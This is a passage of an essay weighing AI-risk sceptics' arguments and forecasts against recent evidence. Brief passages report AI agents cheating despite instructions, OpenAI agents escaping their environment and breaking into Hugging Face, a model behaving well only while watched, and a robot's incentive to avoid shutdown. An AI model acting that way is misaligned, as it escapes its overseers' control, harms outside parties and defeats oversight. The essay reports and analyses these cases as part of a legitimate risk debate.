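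Another of LeCun's forecasts is still unresolved. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years.

In her best-known argument, from a 2020 paper with Alexander Koller, Bender imagines an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages well enough to reply in place of one of them. When the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it has never seen a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller tried a similar question on the model GPT-2 and got nonsense, but later models gave sensible advice. Good advice may not prove understanding, as Bender can reply, but a chess program does not have to understand chess to win, so her reply gives little reason to expect AI to be weak.

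Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. Since then AI models have progressed from making mistakes in school arithmetic to proving theorems that mathematicians could not. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out unfamiliar games without instructions. Marcus points out that newer systems often run ordinary programs or proof checkers, which is close to the mixture of neural networks and explicit rules that he has long recommended. He deserves credit for that advice, but the language models themselves improved much more than his title suggested.

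Also in 2022, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would manage no more than two of five tasks by the end of 2029. The tasks include cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The proof task looks closest to done, since Math Inc.'s system did this for Erdős problem 1196, but the task requires AI to handle any proof.

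Doubts about scaling, the strategy of improving models by making them bigger, were the majority view in an AAAI survey of 475 members that O'Donovan and colleagues cite. In that survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines short-term forecasts by a group that mostly worried about AI risk. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate.

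### Where the sceptics have been right

Marcus has also made good forecasts. In December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, he predicted that it would still make foolish errors and state falsehoods fluently. In March 2024 he predicted, fairly accurately, that the year would bring several models at about GPT-4's level, price wars, no reliable fix for false statements and no huge leap.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, made a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but to change the economy over decades, because companies have to reorganise their work, train people and satisfy regulators. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors. On this view, an AI model can do very well on a test of professional skills long before it changes how people in that profession work.

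In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, by the research group Epoch AI, tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own work. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score almost the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models often settled for their first attempt, missed the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did match a contractor's level when analysing a data centre. The results cover only one organisation, but they support the view that benchmark scores exaggerate how useful a model is.

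*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 software developers. AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but according to MIT Sloan, developers produced only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not increase.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple model with that elasticity, where both start out equally important, 180% more AI effort raises output by only 24%, and unlimited AI effort would raise it by 26%. This limit would disappear if AI learned to do the human part of the work too.

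### Doubts about the danger

LeCun expects machines to become smarter than people eventually, through methods other than today's language models, but he does not expect them to take over. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people have a desire to dominate because they evolved as social animals, and that machines will not have this desire unless people build it in.

Stuart Russell's answer relies on instrumental convergence. A robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't want power. LeCun replied that engineers would also give the robot other goals and safeguards. People make most machines safe this way, but the safeguards have to work, and many of the agents in Sumer Vaid's experiments cheated even though their instructions forbade it.

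Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has done well with less important ones, so a system that misunderstands its goals would fail early, before it could do much harm. They recommend ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limited access. But a model that behaves well only while people are watching would pass those early trials. Companies may also be less careful than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it was far from a catastrophe and OpenAI paused part of its development afterwards.

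The philosopher David Thorstad, who is about as far from AI research as Nick Bostrom, doubts that AI could improve itself explosively, partly because good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

The best reply is that AI might supply the extra researchers. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes the next doubling three times as hard. If the better AI also does research four times as fast, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. If it does research only twice as fast, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows down. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. The software study suggests human bottlenecks could slow progress, at least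 at first. Even if Thorstad is right, people could lose control of AI that improved gradually.

Marcus shows why the two kinds of doubt need separating. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems because he thinks today's AI is unreliable. Bender worries about harms such as bias and says talk of extinction distracts from them. She may be right about the distraction, but the warning of extinction could still be true.

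LeCun's mistake about the table is a reason to trust his forecasts of AI's limits less, but it does not refute his argument about domination, which doesn't depend on that forecast. People who felt safe only because they expected AI to remain weak, however, no longer have a reason to feel safe. The experts' figures, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, give some idea of how much that matters.

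### The sceptics and the six signs

These scores follow the same rules as the scores for Wiener, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Mastery here means mastery of the case for AI risk, not of AI research.

| Case | Mastery | New data | Prediction | Revision | Support | Account | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | 1½ of 6 |
| Marcus, 2024 | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | 3 of 6 |
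| Thorstad, 2024 | Yes | No | Partly | No failure yet | Partly | Partly | 2½ of 5 |
| Bender, 2025 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | 1½ of 6 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | No failure yet | Partly | Partly | 2½ of 5 |

LeCun gets "no" for revision because he kept his general claim about text and moved on to other examples. Marcus gets "partly" for new data because he and a colleague published collections of language-model errors that anyone could check. Narayanan and Kapoor relied mostly on other people's data, as Wegener did.

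The sceptics score no better overall than the warners, who scored 2 or 3. LeCun has the strongest AI credentials in the table but ties for the lowest score. Narayanan and Kapoor would score higher today, because the software study and Epoch AI's test support their claim that AI changes work more slowly than benchmarks suggest. But that claim is about the economy, and neither study measured whether people can keep AI under control.

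### Hype, money and groupthink

Some sceptics dismiss the companies' warnings as advertising. When company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, China described the proposal as a "Cold War tactic", and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* cited experts who also questioned it. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the fear was "a marketing stunt" and wrote that executives soften what they tell the press. He had just given up his job, so he was probably sincere, though he could still be wrong.

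Both sides also have financial interests. AI Impacts belongs to a community whose funding depends on people taking the danger seriously. LeCun worked for Meta when he dismissed the danger, and has since founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. Thorstad had less to gain from his criticism, since he developed much of it at an Oxford institute whose main funder also paid for work on AI risk.

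The charge of groupthink has some basis. Book and Sword's *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism*, a historian's blog post from 2023, points out that many of the best-known people who warned early about AI risk knew each other and shared unusual beliefs. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would be, though this does not refute their arguments. An extreme case is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 AI models the extinction question. The models were trained on much of the same human writing, so their answers are not 241 independent judgments.

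Sceptics can copy each other too. Many share the view that AI companies always exaggerate, and the companies' record gives them good reason. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), the researcher Severin Field accepts that the industry has often overpromised but, after interviewing 25 AI researchers, thinks it is no longer safe to dismiss self-improving AI as hype. A company that exaggerated what its last nine products could do may still be right about the tenth, which is a good reason to rely on measurements by outside groups such as METR and Epoch AI.
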